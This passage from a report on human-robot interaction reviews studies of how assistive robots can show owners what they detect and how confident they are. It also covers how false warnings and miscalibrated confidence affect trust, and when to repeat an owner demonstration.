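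Pagliarani and colleagues also argue that signals have to come early enough for people to respond. A warning about a wine glass is most useful before the robot sets off, because the owner can still book an operator then but can do little once the glass is slipping.

A robot can also show what it perceives. Pascher, Kronhardt and colleagues (2022), in *My Caregiver the Cobot*, tested this with people who had complex motor impairments from spinal cord injuries. Twelve took part online, and the analysis covered 11. They watched a simulated robot arm move over a breakfast table set with five items, including a mug and a carton of milk. A simulated projector beside the gripper marked every item the robot had detected. After 5 to 15 seconds, one mark disappeared, and participants had to click and then identify the item the robot no longer detected.

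The projector could light only a small circle of the table, so the researchers compared three ways of marking items outside it. Halo drew part of a large circle around each item, Wedge drew part of a triangle pointing to it, and Line drew a line towards it.

| Measure | Line | Wedge | Halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the lost item correctly | 94% | 78% | 73% |
| Reaction time | 1.1 s | 2.5 s | 4.3 s |
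| Perceived workload (lower is easier) | 23 | 47 | 41 |

Line was significantly better than Halo on all three measures and placed a significantly lower workload on participants than Wedge. A second experiment with 116 people without impairments also favoured Line. Halo and Wedge convey distance more precisely, but participants only needed to know which item had lost its mark, and the extra detail cluttered the table.

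The fetching robot's owner could tell from a missing line that the robot hadn't detected a wine glass, before its arm knocked the glass over. But the participants in the experiment had nothing else to do and knew that a mark would disappear. An owner who is eating breakfast might not notice a missing line. The experiment also had no group without marks, so it can't show how much they helped. One of the two participants interviewed afterwards said that seeing what the robot had detected helped them trust it. That trust is reasonable for detection, but a line to a glass doesn't show that the robot can grip it.

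### What a confidence figure can add

A robot could also report how likely it is to succeed. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defines such reports as accurate if, for example, the robot succeeds on 80% of the attempts for which it reports 80% confidence.

Wang, Pynadath and Hill, in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, tested confidence reports with a simulated robot that scouted buildings for danger. The analysis covered 140 people, who had to decide whether to put on protective gear before going in. Some had a robot that was always right, and others had one whose faulty camera sometimes led it to call a dangerous building safe. The robot gave its verdict alone, with its confidence, or with what each sensor had detected.

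With the faulty robot, people made the right decision 72% of the time when they heard only the robot's verdict, 92% when they also heard its confidence, and 87% when they heard the sensor readings. The confidence figure helped because it was lower when the robot's other sensors contradicted the camera. Hearing the confidence or the sensor readings made no significant difference with the robot that was always right.

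Both additions also raised trust in the faulty robot, from 4.3 to about 6.1 out of 7, close to the ratings for the perfect one. Participants may have been right to find a robot more useful when it reported how uncertain it was. But they felt they understood how the robot made decisions, even though they couldn't learn from the confidence figure that the camera was broken. A percentage may be enough for an owner deciding whether to send the robot now, but an owner who wants to fix the problem needs to know what the robot can see.

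People don't always act on a robot's report that it is likely to do poorly. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), participants generally took more control when the robot rated its prospects as bad or very bad, but they sometimes left it in automatic mode.

### When the confidence figure is wrong

It is hard to make a robot's confidence accurate. *CalVLA* (2026) explains that a robot can keep choosing its movements confidently after its gripper has missed the object, because its software was trained to imitate successful movements but not to predict whether an attempt would succeed.

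*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates confidence separately, starting with how familiar the robot's situation is. It assigns a random list of +1s and −1s to each moment in a set of successful demonstrations, then trains a small network to predict the lists. If a situation occurs *n* times, the best prediction is the average of its *n* random lists, and the expected square of each entry in that average is 1/*n*. More familiar situations therefore get smaller scores. The network also accounts for how far the task has progressed, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after a lift. *VLAConf* then uses recorded successes and failures to convert the scores into probabilities of success.

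In simulated tasks, handing over to an expert when confidence was low produced more successes than never handing over. Expert help at random moments might also have increased successes, so that comparison alone doesn't show that the method chose the right moments. The confidence figure also depends on the recorded attempts, so an update or a move to another kitchen could make it inaccurate just when the owner most needs it.

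Users are unlikely to notice when an assistant misstates its confidence. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 126 people identified cities from photographs with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Overstated confidence raised the rate at which people followed wrong advice from 28% to 41%, and only 26% of that group recognised that the AI was overconfident. Understated confidence led people to reject more correct advice. The advice improved people's answers by 11.9 percentage points when the stated confidence was accurate, 7.2 when it was too high and 6.5 when it was too low.

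In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the confidence figures were accurate and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters of those with inaccurate figures now recognised the problem. They followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its correct advice, and their overall results did not improve. A disclaimer is therefore a poor substitute for a figure that the maker has checked against the robot's actual results.

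Better self-assessment can help even when the machine's ability stays the same. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, compared two image classifiers that were both 80% accurate and asked for help when unsure. One used its ordinary output probabilities as its confidence, and the other had a second network trained to predict when it would be wrong. In the first round, eight people each sorted 50 images with each classifier. The second network reduced unnecessary interventions from 9.4 to 4.1 and uncorrected errors from 4.8 to 2.4. A second round with eight more people had similar results. All 16 were engineers or scientists with experience of AI, and their only job was to supervise the classifier, so the benefit might be smaller for a busy robot owner.

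### How much attention signals cost

Warmsley and colleagues cite earlier findings that constantly monitoring such information can increase workload. Occasional warnings demand less attention, but owners may start ignoring them if too many are false. Suppose the fetching robot warns before 80% of its failures and, by mistake, before 10% of its successes. In the maker's tests, it failed with ten of 200 cups and 40 of 100 wine glasses.

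| Object | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 cups | 8 | 19 | 30% |
| 100 wine glasses | 32 | 6 | 84% |

The warning system detects failures equally well with cups and glasses, but most of its warnings about cups are false because the robot rarely drops one. An owner who learns to ignore them might ignore the warnings about glasses too. The maker could avoid this by requiring stronger signs of trouble before the robot warns about a cup.

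### When to repeat the demonstration

Signals during use can't replace a demonstration if the owner no longer knows what the signals mean or which jobs the robot can now do. There is evidence that owners' beliefs can become inaccurate on each of the occasions below, but the case for repeating the demonstration rests mostly on reasoning.

| Occasion | What rests on evidence | What rests on reasoning |
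|---|---|---|
| A limit hasn't come up for several weeks | Drivers forgot limits they hadn't met | A short reminder would be enough |
| An update, a repair or noticeable wear | Drone users kept relying on automation after its reliability fell | New test results and a few fetches would correct owners' beliefs |
| A new room | Changes in the scene can make robots fail | Owners would learn which skills had suffered |
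| A new household member | What drivers learn at the start affects how well they understand a system | The same session would suit someone joining a home that already has the robot |

A repeat session can be much shorter than the first. If an update changes only how the robot grips glassware, the owner needs the new success rate and one or two examples, but doesn't need to practise safe stops again. In a new room, a few fetches can reveal fixed problems, such as a shelf that is too high or a cupboard that blocks the camera's view. They can't establish a new success rate, because four perfect fetches are still compatible with a rate of 47%.

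Reminders may work best when they are relevant, as the warnings did in the drone experiment. The robot could mention that it can't detect hot pans when its owner sends it to the stove, and skip the reminder if the owner has recently dealt with that limit correctly.

A new household member still needs the session, even if they watch the robot at work every day. An experienced owner sends it mainly for cups and carries the wine glasses by hand, so the newcomer sees about 95% of the fetches succeed and has no way of knowing that the owner has already ruled out the jobs it does badly.
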